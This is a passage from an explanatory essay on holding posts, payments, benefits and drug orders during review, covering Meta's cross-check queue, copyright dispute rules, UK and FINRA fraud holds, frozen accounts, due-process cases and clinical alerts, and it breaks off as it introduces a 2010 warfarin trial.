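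The expiry rule also took effect too late to prevent much harm. On the viewing curve used earlier, a post gets 98% of its views within two days. Removing a legitimate post after that prevents few views, but it can still penalize the account and destroy a record that people may want a year later.

In a separate case, the Oversight Board described another Meta system, which looks for likely mistakes after Meta has acted, so the post is already down during the second review. A network could use both systems, reviewing news and political posts before acting on them, because those posts lose the most by being hidden, and correcting mistakes on other posts afterward.

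### The Board's proposal and Meta's reply

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta stop leaving everything up by default. If the first assessment found a severe violation, Meta should hide or remove the post during the review, and replace any hidden post with a notice. For less severe cases, it could slow the post's spread. The Board also wanted Meta to have enough reviewers to clear the backlog, and warned against shortening the queue simply by selecting fewer posts for review.

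Meta answered that it already removed some "extremely high severity content" during review and made some other posts less visible. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's account that flagged posts in both queues remained fully accessible. Meta's exception may have been very narrow, since Meta didn't list the categories it covered.

Meta turned down several other recommendations. The Board wanted public labels on the accounts of politicians, media organisations and business partners on the lists, and a message to anyone who reported one of their posts. Meta said this would make the accounts targets for attackers and encourage abuse of the system. The worry is reasonable for a little-known dissident, but the Board had exempted human rights defenders from the labelling unless they opted in. Secrecy does very little to protect a footballer with 100 million followers, because attackers will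 assume he is on the list anyway. Meta also refused to let users apply for a place, saying people would game the process and use up staff time.

Meta refused to let past overturn rates determine what happens to a post during review, arguing that this "could create an assumption of a violation before the review is conducted". But leaving the post up also involves an assumption, that the flag is probably wrong or the harm small. Meta has a better point about groups of users. If flags on posts in one language had usually been right, hiding every new flagged post in that language would penalise people for what other speakers had written. A network can avoid much of this by grouping posts by type of violation instead, hiding suspected intimate images at once and leaving suspected spam up.

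Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review. It pointed to its published figures on *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating content. Prevalence can't be used to measure the harm caused by a delay, because even 56 million views are a tiny share of the total on Facebook and Instagram. The number the Board asked for is close to what a designer needs to estimate $A$, the harm a post does before the review.

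### What has changed since 2022

By mid-2023 Meta had cleared the backlog of cases involving listed users, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the cases opened in the first half of that year, Meta also cut the time to resolution by 96% from the previous half-year, which would turn a five-day wait into about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which would include any like the one that waited 222 days. Meta also cut 55% from a separate list that fully exempted some accounts from particular rules.

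To prevent new backlogs, Meta said it would explore applying the general queue's expiry rule to listed users' posts during surges. This would stop posts from waiting for months, but it would cause the same mistakes as in the general queue unless reviewers first checked what share of the expired posts were legitimate.

According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users. One result was more investment in a system that sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. If three independent reviewers each misjudge one post in ten, the majority decision will be wrong in 2.8% of cases, whether the post is harmful or legitimate. Majority voting therefore lacks the old bias towards leaving posts up, though three reviews still take longer than one.

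The biggest change was in what gets flagged. In January 2025, Meta said it would stop scanning for "less severe policy violations" and focus its software on terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, InnovationAus reports. It also said it would end most demotions based only on a software prediction that a post might break the rules. By March 2026, Meta was describing a company-wide move from automated detection to user reports. An insulting post that software might once have caught within minutes can now stay up until somebody complains, and no interim rule applies before then. But the software also wrongly flags fewer legitimate posts.

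According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug very briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. The 0.1% figure is a share of everything people post, so if they posted 200 billion items, it would mean 200 million mistakes. Users whose posts Meta has just removed also can't tell from this figure how likely it is that the removal was wrong.

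Nobody outside Meta can yet tell how well cross-check works. In its March 2026 update, Meta said it had built a dashboard to track overturn rates and other trends, but was still validating the figures before deciding how to publish them. It was also still working on a measure of how long violating posts spend at each stage of review. More than three years after the Board's opinion, Meta had not separated the users it lists to protect free expression from those it lists for business reasons.

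### Two copyright rules that divide the loss

Meta's queues put the whole cost of a wait on one side. Copyright disputes have produced two rules that share it.

YouTube's Content ID software compares uploads with recordings and films that rights holders have supplied. Suppose a cookery teacher uses 20 seconds of a song, the software finds the match, and the record company claims the video's advertising income. The teacher believes she has permission and disputes the claim. If both sides want the video to carry advertising, it stays up, and YouTube holds the income separately until the dispute is over. If she disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds the income from the day of the claim. If she disputes it later, YouTube holds only the income from the day of her dispute onwards. The claim expires if the record company doesn't respond within 30 days.

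This works because YouTube can hold the advertising money until the dispute is settled, but can't bring back the audience a video would lose while it was down. Viewers lose nothing, and the winner eventually gets the full amount. The teacher's only loss is the delay, although that could be serious if she relies on the channel to pay her rent. The rule is much less useful when the claimant wants something other than money, as when a singer objects to her song being used in a racist video.

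The process also has a weakness that holding the money makes easy to miss. The record company that made the claim is the first to review the teacher's dispute. If the company rejects the dispute and she appeals, it has to either drop the claim or file a formal legal request to remove the video.

Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, a platform that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from liability for its user's infringement. The user can send a counter-notice, which the platform must pass on to the claimant. To stay protected against a complaint from the user, the platform must then restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the claimant first tells the platform that they have gone to court.

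The material starts out offline, which favours the claimant, but the poster gets it back if the claimant doesn't sue by the deadline. The platform doesn't have to work out who owns the song. Because suing is expensive, a claimant with a weak case will probably let the deadline pass, and the material will return without anyone having judged it.

Two or three weeks offline may not matter much for a cookery lesson, but for protest footage with a song playing in the background, it is as bad as permanent removal. In the counter-notice, the poster must also give their name and address and accept the authority of an American court, and the claimant receives a copy. A dissident who posts anonymously may prefer to lose the video, which makes the rule attractive to abusive claimants.

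### What the EU's Digital Services Act leaves open

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act regulates reports, explanations and complaints more closely than what happens to a post while it waits for review. Platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a timely and careful way. If a platform removes, demotes or demonetizes a post because it considers it illegal or against its rules, it must give the poster reasons by the time the restriction starts. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and may not decide them by automated means alone. In the Al-Shifa case, according to the Oversight Board, Meta's software rejected the user's appeal based on "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Rejecting an EU user's appeal that way would probably break the Act.

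The Act does not specify whether a post stays visible while a moderator considers a report or complaint, and it sets no deadline in days for the platform's own review. Users can take a dispute to an independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide, and the post may be either up or down during that time.

The liability rules push platforms to remove content that is clearly illegal. A platform that knows about illegal content must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. But a report counts as knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act therefore gives platforms a strong reason to remove an explicit death threat, but very little reason to remove a violent video whose legality depends on why somebody posted it.

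### A hard case: videos of the dead in Iran

In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed protesters and the authorities cut off the internet. The following month, one Instagram user posted a video of badly injured people, most of them apparently dead, in what the caption described as a Tehran hospital. Another posted similar footage from morgues in Mashhad. Meta removed both. Its rules ban videos of exposed organs outside medical settings but allow exceptions for posts that document abuses. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) explains that Meta admitted its mistake after the users appealed to the Board. Meta restored the videos for adults only, behind a warning screen.

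The first reason to leave such a video up is that people need it. The first user, who claimed to be a professional journalist, called the footage evidence of a massacre, and the second wanted to help families find their dead. With the internet cut off, little other evidence may get out. The Oversight Board adds that these posts have much of their value in the first hours and days after the events, so restoring them later can't fully make up for a mistaken removal. This argument is weaker for these two videos, which appeared weeks after the killings, than for footage posted the same night. Even so, a family still searching in February would have lost something each day the video was down.

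There are also serious reasons to take it down. A mother could come across her son's body while looking through holiday photographs, and nobody can undo that. Viewers who sympathise with the killers may share the same footage to mock the dead or frighten other protesters. Software that recognises an open wound may not recognise why someone shared the footage, and a moderator who doesn't read Farsi may struggle to tell too.

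Suppose that 40% of flagged videos like these break the rules, and that openly showing a harmful one until the review does as much harm as hiding a legitimate one, 100 units each. Suppose also that a warning screen reduces the harm from a violating video to 20 units but does 25 units of harm to a legitimate one, because some people don't click through. Leaving the video up then has an expected harm of 40 units, hiding it 60, and covering it 23. With these figures, the screen is the best choice whenever the chance of a violation is between 24% and 79%.

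People who care more about the viewers would still choose to cover the video. If they triple the weight on the harm of showing a bad video, the total harm is 120 for leaving it up, 60 for hiding it and 39 for covering it. People who care more about the record might prefer to leave it up. If they triple the weight on the harm of losing a legitimate video, the total is 40 for leaving it up, 180 for hiding it and 53 for covering it. For them, covering the video is better only if the warning screen loses less than about 18% of the video's value. Meta could estimate that loss by measuring how many people turn away at a warning.

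That measurement should cover the other restrictions too. A relative looking for a body will click through a warning, but an age limit shuts out a 17-year-old searching for her brother, and a video excluded from recommendations may never reach either of them. While these videos await review, it is probably best to put them behind a warning screen without reducing their distribution, and to add an age limit only if it excludes few of the people who need the footage. If no Farsi-speaking moderator is free for two days, the video can stay behind the screen, since each extra day does much less harm than it would if the video were hidden.

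The same calculation gives a different result for images like those Neymar posted. Each willing viewer harms the victim, so a warning screen might leave 90% of the harm in place. If it also removed a quarter of a legitimate post's value, the two shares would add up to 1.15, and because that is more than 1, the screen could never be the best choice. Hiding an innocent beach photograph for a few hours does its owner little harm, so a platform should hide a suspected intimate image at once, even if most of the flags are wrong.

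## Payments, accounts and benefits held on suspicion of fraud

A short delay does much less harm to the value of a payment than to that of a news video. A £9,000 transfer that arrives on Friday instead of Tuesday is still £9,000, but a scammer who receives it on Tuesday may have moved it out of reach by Wednesday. For most suspicious payments, a hold is therefore better than releasing the money before the review. The case for a hold is weaker when somebody needs the money to live on, or when the hold covers much more than the suspicious payment.

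### Why a sent payment is hard to recover

In an *authorised push payment* scam, a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money herself, perhaps by posing as her solicitor and giving her new account details. Because she ordered the payment, her bank can't simply reverse it as it might reverse a purchase on a stolen card. Once the money arrives, only the receiving bank can block it, and the fraudster may already have passed it through several accounts or turned it into cash or cryptocurrency. Edmonds Marshall McMahon, a law firm that sees many such cases, reports in *The new Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* that victims often realise only after the money has gone abroad.

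The receiving bank can still stop the money after it arrives. If releasing an incoming payment would break money-laundering law, the bank is not liable for the delay, according to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks. But the receiving bank has to become suspicious before its customer moves the money on, which may take only minutes. The sending bank can take days, provided it acts before the payment leaves.

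### A flagged transfer under the UK rules

Suppose a customer orders a £9,000 transfer on Monday 7 December 2026, and her bank's fraud model flags it.

The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The FCA describes this standard as more than speculation but less than knowledge, with an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because most people make one occasionally. A high score from a model that mainly detects unusual behaviour should start an enquiry, but may not justify a hold by itself. If the customer tells the bank that her solicitor emailed new account details that morning, the bank probably has reasonable grounds.

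If the bank misses Tuesday's deadline, it cannot use the extra time. A fraud team with a two-day backlog would therefore lose the power to hold payments when it had the most to check. The team needs a quick first review to decide which payments justify a hold, and a slower second review to decide whether to pay them.

By the end of Tuesday, the bank must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and anything it needs from her. The FCA thinks the notice should explain the risk in terms she can understand, and that the bank will probably need staff she can talk to by phone or in a branch. The bank should not notify her if it comes to suspect she is part of the fraud, or if the law forbids warning her. During the delay, the money stays in her account and earns interest, but she can't spend it.

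The hold can last until the end of the fourth business day after the order, which here is Friday 11 December. CMS describes the extra time as 72 hours, but weekends and bank holidays don't count. If she had placed the order on Wednesday 23 December, the bank could have held it until the end of Thursday 31 December, eight days later.

The bank may use the time only to contact her or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must pay as soon as it establishes that it should, so it can't make a policy of holding every flagged payment until the fourth day.

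A hold gives the bank time to talk the customer out of a payment, even if its investigator already knows that the payment is a scam. Banks told the FCA that victims often trust the fraudster, and that a customer whose bank refuses her payment may send the money through another bank. The final guidance confirms that the rules allow a bank to try to change her mind.

On Friday night the bank has to pay or refuse. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious by then but had learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The hold therefore has a firm time limit but no standard outcome, so two banks with the same evidence could make opposite choices.

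The power covers only sterling transfers within the UK that the payer starts herself, so it excludes foreign transfers and ordinary card payments. It also doesn't apply if the bank suspects its own customer of fraud. In that case the bank may have to report her and wait for consent under the money-laundering rules, which can take much longer.

The FCA included a list of warning signs in its draft but later dropped it. Many firms had said the list would go out of date and push them to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep it because they feared delays to legitimate payments. Both concerns were reasonable, because a list makes decisions more predictable but is also easy to turn into an automatic hold.

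### Who pays for a mistaken hold

The bank must cover any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, even if it later refuses the payment. For example, if a credit card company charges a customer £12 because the delay made her payment late, the bank owes her £12. The government's explanatory memorandum, which Better Regulation reproduces, says that this liability should also encourage banks to use the power carefully.

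The bank isn't liable for wider losses, such as the profit from an investment the customer couldn't make in time. A house buyer whose deposit arrives late could therefore recover a late-payment charge but probably not the cost of losing the house. In the earlier example, that loss brought the cost of a mistaken hold to £3,000 and the threshold for a hold to 37.5%. If the bank has to pay only £50 of the £3,000 but bears the full £5,000 loss from a scam, its own threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1%, so a bank that considered only its own costs would hold nearly every flagged deposit.

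Propertymark, the professional body for estate agents, asked whether the rules were "a sledgehammer to crack a nut", according to Edmonds Marshall McMahon. The choice of three extra days also had little analysis behind it. RPC's *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), the official review of the impact assessment, pointed out that the government could have discussed other lengths.

Some of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the bank. A shop may accept bank transfers through an app that starts the transfer for the customer. If the customer's bank holds the payment, the shop may think the sale has failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. Some firms asked the FCA to make banks tell the app about a delay. The FCA did not require this in its guidance, but said it would consider the idea in its wider policy on such apps.

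Nobody seems to have published how often British banks use the extra time, or how many of the delayed payments were genuine. The FCA expects each bank to record its grounds for suspicion, the length of the delay, the payment's value, whether the bank completed or refused it, and whether the customer was vulnerable. In November 2024 the FCA planned to collect data through its normal supervision first and consult on a permanent monitoring system later.

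Even good records of this kind would not give the overturn rate directly, because a bank may complete a payment when a deceived customer insists on it and may refuse a legitimate one when the customer never answers the phone. To find out how many holds were mistaken, the bank would have to follow up a random sample of both completed and refused payments some weeks later, when most victims would have realised they had been deceived.

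Total fraud losses can't show how well the holds work either. The rules took effect three weeks after banks became responsible for reimbursing most victims of these scams, and the PSR, the payments regulator, attributes a fall in losses of about £73 million a year to the reimbursement policy.

### American brokers and holds that last for months

American brokerage firms can hold a suspicious withdrawal for much longer. FINRA, a private body that regulates these firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets the terms in Rule 2165. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. If the firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a customer, it can hold a withdrawal or a trade for 15 business days, and in some cases 25.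 It can add another 30 business days if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court and still believes the customer is being exploited.

The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks. If a state agency asks for more time, even by phone, the hold can continue past that limit.

These holds last longer than British ones mainly because a British bank is waiting for its own investigator and its customer, whereas an American broker is often waiting for public agencies that it can't make work faster. These agencies, known as adult protective services, investigate the abuse of older and vulnerable people. Their national association says that investigations of financial exploitation can take more than a year, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026).

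In that notice, published in January 2026, FINRA proposed three further extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. The firm could use each extension only if it had followed up with the agency, received no response, and still believed that exploitation was taking place. For the first extension, it would also have to notify the people authorised to use the account and the customer's *trusted contact*, someone she has named for the firm to call if it has concerns about her.

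The evidence that firms need this much time is thin. In a 2020 FINRA survey, about 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. About 59% of respondents said that matters exceeding that limit took 51 to 100 business days on average. FINRA infers that most matters still end within 55 days. But these are percentages of firms, so a broker with one slow case counts as much as a broker with a hundred, and the survey can't show what share of holds expire before an agency answers.

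The earlier rule for extending a deadline helps test the proposal. Suppose a broker suspects that a man is pressing his 80-year-old aunt to withdraw $25,000, and puts the chance of exploitation at 40%. If the hold expires without an answer, the broker will release the money, at an expected loss of $10,000. If the agency answers a fifth of its outstanding cases during each 30-day extension, and answers them correctly, one extension reduces the expected loss by $2,000. If waiting would cost the aunt $1,000 when the withdrawal is legitimate, the expected cost is $600 and the extension is justified. If she needs the money for a place in a care home and waiting would cost her $4,000, the expected cost is $2,400 and the broker should release the money.

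The result depends a lot on how likely the agency is to answer. If it answers only one case in twenty during an extension, the extension is worth $500, which is too little even in the cheaper case. This is a problem for FINRA's proposal, because an agency that has not responded in 11 weeks may well be too busy to respond in the next six. A firm could reasonably extend the hold if the agency had confirmed that someone was working on the case, but it has much less reason to do so if the agency has not replied.

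### The proposed speed bump for all customers

Younger customers fall for scams too, and usually no agency has the job of investigating on their behalf. FINRA therefore proposed a second rule, 2166, in its January notice. It would let firms delay a withdrawal or trade by a customer of any age for up to five business days if they reasonably believed fraud was involved. The main purpose of this "speed bump", as FINRA calls it, is to let the firm talk to the customer away from the fraudster's influence and persuade her not to go ahead.

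In January FINRA considered limiting holds to ten business days but chose five, because a longer delay could make customers miss investment opportunities and further restrict their use of their own money. After firms and advocacy groups asked for more time, the August filing set the limit at ten, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). The argument for ten days is that firms would have more time to investigate, reach customers who are hard to contact, and perhaps arrange a meeting in person.

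Some indirect evidence supports a pause. FINRA cites research finding that strong emotion makes people more susceptible to fraud and that knowing about a particular scam helps to protect them. Neither result shows whether a ten-day pause works better than a five-day one. A customer who has calmed down after two days may need no more time, but one who has believed in an online romance for a year may need much more than ten days.

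Delaying a trade, unlike delaying a bank transfer, also exposes the customer to changes in the share price. If she wants to sell $20,000 worth of shares and the price falls by 8% during the hold, she loses $1,600, even if the firm then carries out her order. FINRA acknowledges that holds may cause investors to miss opportunities and may disrupt urgent payments, but says it can't estimate how large these harms would be. Without such an estimate, nobody can calculate the threshold at which a hold becomes worthwhile.

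Holds could also last longer than ten days. Some firms already use clauses in their customer agreements to place holds, sometimes for more than five business days, and the January proposal would have left them free to continue. Rule 2166 is a *safe harbor*, so it protects firms that follow its terms from certain other FINRA rules, but no firm would have to use it.

FINRA (2026) filed both changes with the SEC on 13 August 2026. Neither had taken effect by the start of December. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* listed no decision on them among its releases from 15 October to 23 November, and FINRA's *Notices* had announced no new rule.

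Congress has moved faster on a similar power for mutual funds. Almazora (2026) reports in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* that the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 18 November 2026, after the House approved it by 414 to 2. It then needed only the president's signature. Funds that opted in could hold a suspicious withdrawal by an older or impaired investor for 15 business days, and for another ten if they confirmed that someone was exploiting the investor. FINRA's proposed extensions depend on the firm hearing nothing, rather than on such a finding.

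| Rule | Customers covered | Longest hold without an outside request or order |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Payers of UK sterling transfers, though larger businesses can opt out | End of the fourth business day after the order |
| FINRA Rule 2165, in force | 65 or over, or impaired | 55 business days |
| FINRA Rule 2165, proposed | The same | 145 business days |
| FINRA Rule 2166, proposed | All adults | 10 business days |
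| Mutual fund bill | 65 or over, or impaired | 25 business days |

### The arguments over longer holds

The main argument for longer holds is that stolen retirement savings are rarely recovered, and retired people have little time to rebuild them. Almazora cites FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing more than $7.7 billion to fraud in 2025, up 59% from the year before. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, supports the 145-day limit because firms need time to investigate and deal with protective services, the police and other agencies.

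The industry does not agree on this. InvestmentNews reports that Chris Iacovella, who heads another trade group, the American Securities Association, wants firms to be able to intervene when they see warning signs but objects to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. The two groups may be thinking of different customers. An extra three months could protect the savings of a customer who is being exploited, but one who is not would have to keep explaining a decision she was entitled to make.

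Yon (2026), writing as an individual investor, raised a similar worry in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*. Yon supported efforts to protect people from fraud but feared that firms could use the rules for "unjustified interference" in the name of protection.

Because both FINRA rules are optional, a firm that ignores an obvious scam doesn't break them, although FINRA accepts that the customer may sue. A firm that holds a legitimate withdrawal in good faith is protected from the FINRA rules that would otherwise require it to act promptly. The customer bears most of the loss from either mistake. Britain's rule on interest and charges is narrow, but it at least makes the bank pay a small amount when it causes a delay.

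FINRA limits how much of an account a firm can block. A firm may restrict the whole account only if it has a way to let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills, and uses it. If it blocks payments it has no reason to suspect, it loses the rule's protection.

### Freezing a whole account over one deposit

In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for consumer finance, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because of a faulty automated filter. When the filter flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent, the bank locked the customer out of all the money in the account, although it could have taken less harmful steps. Customers waited at least two weeks on average to get their money back.

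Suppose a customer has $2,400 in her account, including $900 from a cheque that the filter flagged as suspicious. If the bank holds only the $900, it can't lose money on the cheque, and she can still pay her rent from the other $1,500. If it freezes the whole account, it gets no more protection from the cheque, and she can't pay her rent. The narrow hold is therefore better whatever the probability of fraud, $p$, and however accurate the filter is.

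A wider freeze makes sense when the bank suspects that a thief has taken control of the account, because any payment from it could then be theft. The bank could still let through the customer's usual rent and electricity payments to the usual recipients, since those payments are of little use to a thief. It should also give the customer a quick way to prove her identity, so that she can resolve the suspicion herself.

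Under US law, a financial practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. If a narrower hold would stop the same fraud, a full freeze adds harm without adding any benefit. The CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion to customers, but the order also covered misconduct in car loans and mortgages, so the sums don't show how seriously the CFPB took the account freezes.

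The customers in Bank of America's case had even less to fall back on. During the pandemic, the bank paid unemployment benefits for California and several other states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole from many of these cards, and the cardholders reported the thefts. According to the CFPB's 2022 order, in the autumn of 2020 the bank stopped investigating these reports properly and began to rely on a filter with a simple set of warning signs. The bank rejected any report that triggered the filter and froze the card.

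A person who had lost $300 to a thief could therefore lose access to the rest of her benefits by complaining about the theft. The CFPB found that the bank also made it hard for people to get their cards unfrozen. The CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate cardholders.

This was a hold without an exit. The money stayed on the card, so the bank could have released it at any time, but no deadline forced a decision and the cardholder had no reliable way to obtain one. Someone whose rent is due cannot pay it with money on a frozen card. A deadline would have helped only if the bank had enough staff to meet it, or if a rule released at least part of the money once the deadline passed.

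### California's suspended unemployment claims

Around New Year 2021, while Bank of America was freezing cards, California's Employment Development Department suspended 1.4 million unemployment claims that it suspected were fraudulent. Criminals had been claiming benefits on a huge scale in other people's names, including those of prisoners, and the state had little hope of getting the money back.

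The suspension also created an enormous queue at once. If the department could have cleared 20,000 claims a day, the last claimant would have waited 70 working days, or 14 weeks. If it had started with a smaller group, it could have suspended only as many claims as its staff could check, and learned how accurate the flags were before it stopped everyone's money.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of 1.1 million flagged claims were later confirmed as legitimate, an overturn rate of about 55%. The state suspended 1.4 million claims, so the two totals may not describe exactly the same group.

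Even with a high overturn rate, whether the suspension was a mistake depends on how much money it saved and how much it harmed legitimate claimants. Suppose each claim paid $600 a week and the state could recover nothing from fraudsters. If all of the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent, suspending the whole group would have saved $300 million a week. That would have been worthwhile if a week without benefits did less than $500 worth of harm, on average, to each of the 600,000 legitimate claimants. Someone with savings might lose very little by being paid late, but someone who was evicted, or who borrowed at high interest to buy food, could lose far more than $500.

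The assumption that all the others were fraudulent is also doubtful. The department confirmed claims by asking people to prove their identity, and some honest claimants will have failed because they had moved house, couldn't upload a document or gave up on the phone line. If 100,000 of the unconfirmed claims were legitimate, the saving falls to $240 million a week, spread over 700,000 honest people, and the break-even harm drops to about $340. If the state counted every unconfirmed claim as prevented fraud, it would make the same mistake as the marketplace that labels expired listings "refused".

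In July 2021 California introduced *conditional payments*. If a person had received at least one week of benefits and then waited more than two weeks for a decision on whether she was still eligible, the department would pay her until it decided. If it found that she had not been eligible, she might have to repay the money.

This limited an open-ended hold to about two weeks, after which payment proceeded. It suits doubts about eligibility, such as whether the claimant was looking for work or had refused a job. The department knows who the claimant is in these cases, so it can ask for the money back, which lowers the cost of a mistaken payment. A criminal using a stolen identity won't repay the money, and a first payment is weak evidence that the claim is genuine, because many fraudsters had received one. When the state suspects identity theft, it still needs to do a quick identity check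 before it pays.

The possibility of having to repay the money also burdens honest people. A claimant who misunderstood a question on a form could spend three months of benefits on rent and then have to repay all of it. Some people would rather wait than take that risk, so the state should explain the risk before the first conditional payment arrives.

### The right to be paid during a review

Since 1970, American courts have considered whether the government may stop a person's benefits before hearing her side. The Constitution forbids state and federal governments from taking a person's property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court treats benefits a person is legally entitled to as a kind of property. The rule binds public agencies, so a customer whose bank freezes her account usually has to rely on her contract and consumer law instead.

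In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on welfare in New York City challenged how officials ended their payments. The city gave recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could appear in person only at a hearing after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that recipients were entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped, with a chance to speak, bring evidence and question the witnesses against them. The hearing could be informal, but payments had to continue until the official in charge had decided.

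Justice Brennan reasoned for the majority that stopping welfare may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It also makes that person less able to win, because someone who has to spend the day looking for food has little time to argue with a welfare office. A hold can therefore make the review that is supposed to correct it less accurate.

Justice Black, dissenting, pointed out that the state would never recover most of the money it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. He also expected officials to respond by investigating applicants more thoroughly before paying them, so the honest poor would wait longer for their first payment. A hold on new applications is much harder to challenge than the end of an existing payment, so this shift could harm applicants without breaking the rule.

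California lost a related case a year later. It had been stopping unemployment benefits whenever an employer appealed against an official's finding that a former worker was eligible. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this broke a federal law requiring states to pay benefits "when due", so it did not decide whether the practice was also unconstitutional. The state had already heard from both sides and found the worker eligible, so the ruling is less relevant to claims where officials doubt that the claimant is a real person.

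In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court limited the principle. George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits until officials concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before the payments stopped but could have a hearing only afterwards. The Court decided, six to two, that this was enough.

It set out three factors for deciding how much process a person is due:

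1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much other safeguards would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the money and work that those safeguards would require.

The Court gave two main reasons for treating Eldridge differently from the New York families. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so a person who loses them may have savings or a working spouse, and can otherwise apply for welfare. And disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper, whereas a welfare decision may depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

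The factors resemble the comparison behind a hold, and they can lead to opposite results in different cases. Suppose an agency plans to stop payments to 100 people, is wrong about ten of them, and takes two months to hold hearings. If it keeps paying everyone until then, each of the 90 ineligible people receives $800, and the agency recovers a quarter of that money, so it loses $54,000. Continuing the payments is worthwhile if two months without money would harm each of the ten eligible people by more than $5,400. Harm that large is plausible for a family that would lose its home, but less plausible for a person with a year's savings.

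Eldridge's own circumstances fit the assumption badly. Brennan, now in dissent, noted that after the benefits stopped, the family lost its house and furniture and had to sleep in one bed. The Court also acknowledged that more than a year, rather than two months, passed between the end of payments and a final decision after a hearing. A rule based on what most recipients can afford will do the most damage to those who can't afford to wait, unless it includes an exception for hardship.

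The two sides also disagreed about the overturn rate. Reversals came to 58.6% of the decisions appealed as far as a hearing, but 3.3% of all decisions to stop benefits. The first figure overstates the error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the second understates it because it treats everyone who gave up as rightly cut off. The Court thought neither figure could settle the question, but it gave the lower one some weight.

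Congress later gave disability recipients most of what Eldridge had asked for. Since 1983, recipients who appeal a finding that they have recovered have been able to keep their benefits until an administrative law judge decides the case. If they lose, they may have to repay the money, though the government can waive the debt if they appealed in good faith and can't afford to repay it. The waiver matters most to people like the Eldridges, who could not have risked having to repay a year of benefits to keep their house.

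## Drug orders and clinical alerts waiting for a clinician

Deciding whether to hold a drug order or let it proceed is harder than making the same decision about most payments. A state that wrongly stops someone's disability payments can pay the missing months later, but a patient who misses doses of a blood thinner may have a stroke before the hospital can correct the mistake. Giving a dose that nobody has checked can be just as dangerous.

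### Alerts a doctor can dismiss, and alerts that block the order

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. The review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes two kinds of alert. A *soft stop* usually lets the order proceed once the doctor acknowledges the alert. A *hard stop* blocks the order, or lets it proceed only after a substantial extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist.

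A soft stop asks the doctor who has just made a decision to reconsider it without a second reviewer, usually in a few seconds and in the middle of other work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review from 2025, still cites an older review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. One reason for the overrides is that many alerts have little clinical relevance. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* explains that doctors who see too many alerts can become less responsive to the important ones too.

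A hospital can't tell from a high override rate alone whether doctors are ignoring real dangers. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts point to a serious problem. A doctor who overrides 90 may have acted on all ten serious alerts, but a doctor who chose ten alerts at random would have the same override rate and would miss, on average, nine of the ten serious problems. To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital would have to ask pharmacists to check a sample of the overridden alerts.

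### The Philadelphia trial

A hard stop seems the obvious remedy when doctors keep dismissing a danger. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested one in a randomised trial, published in 2010, for the combination of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

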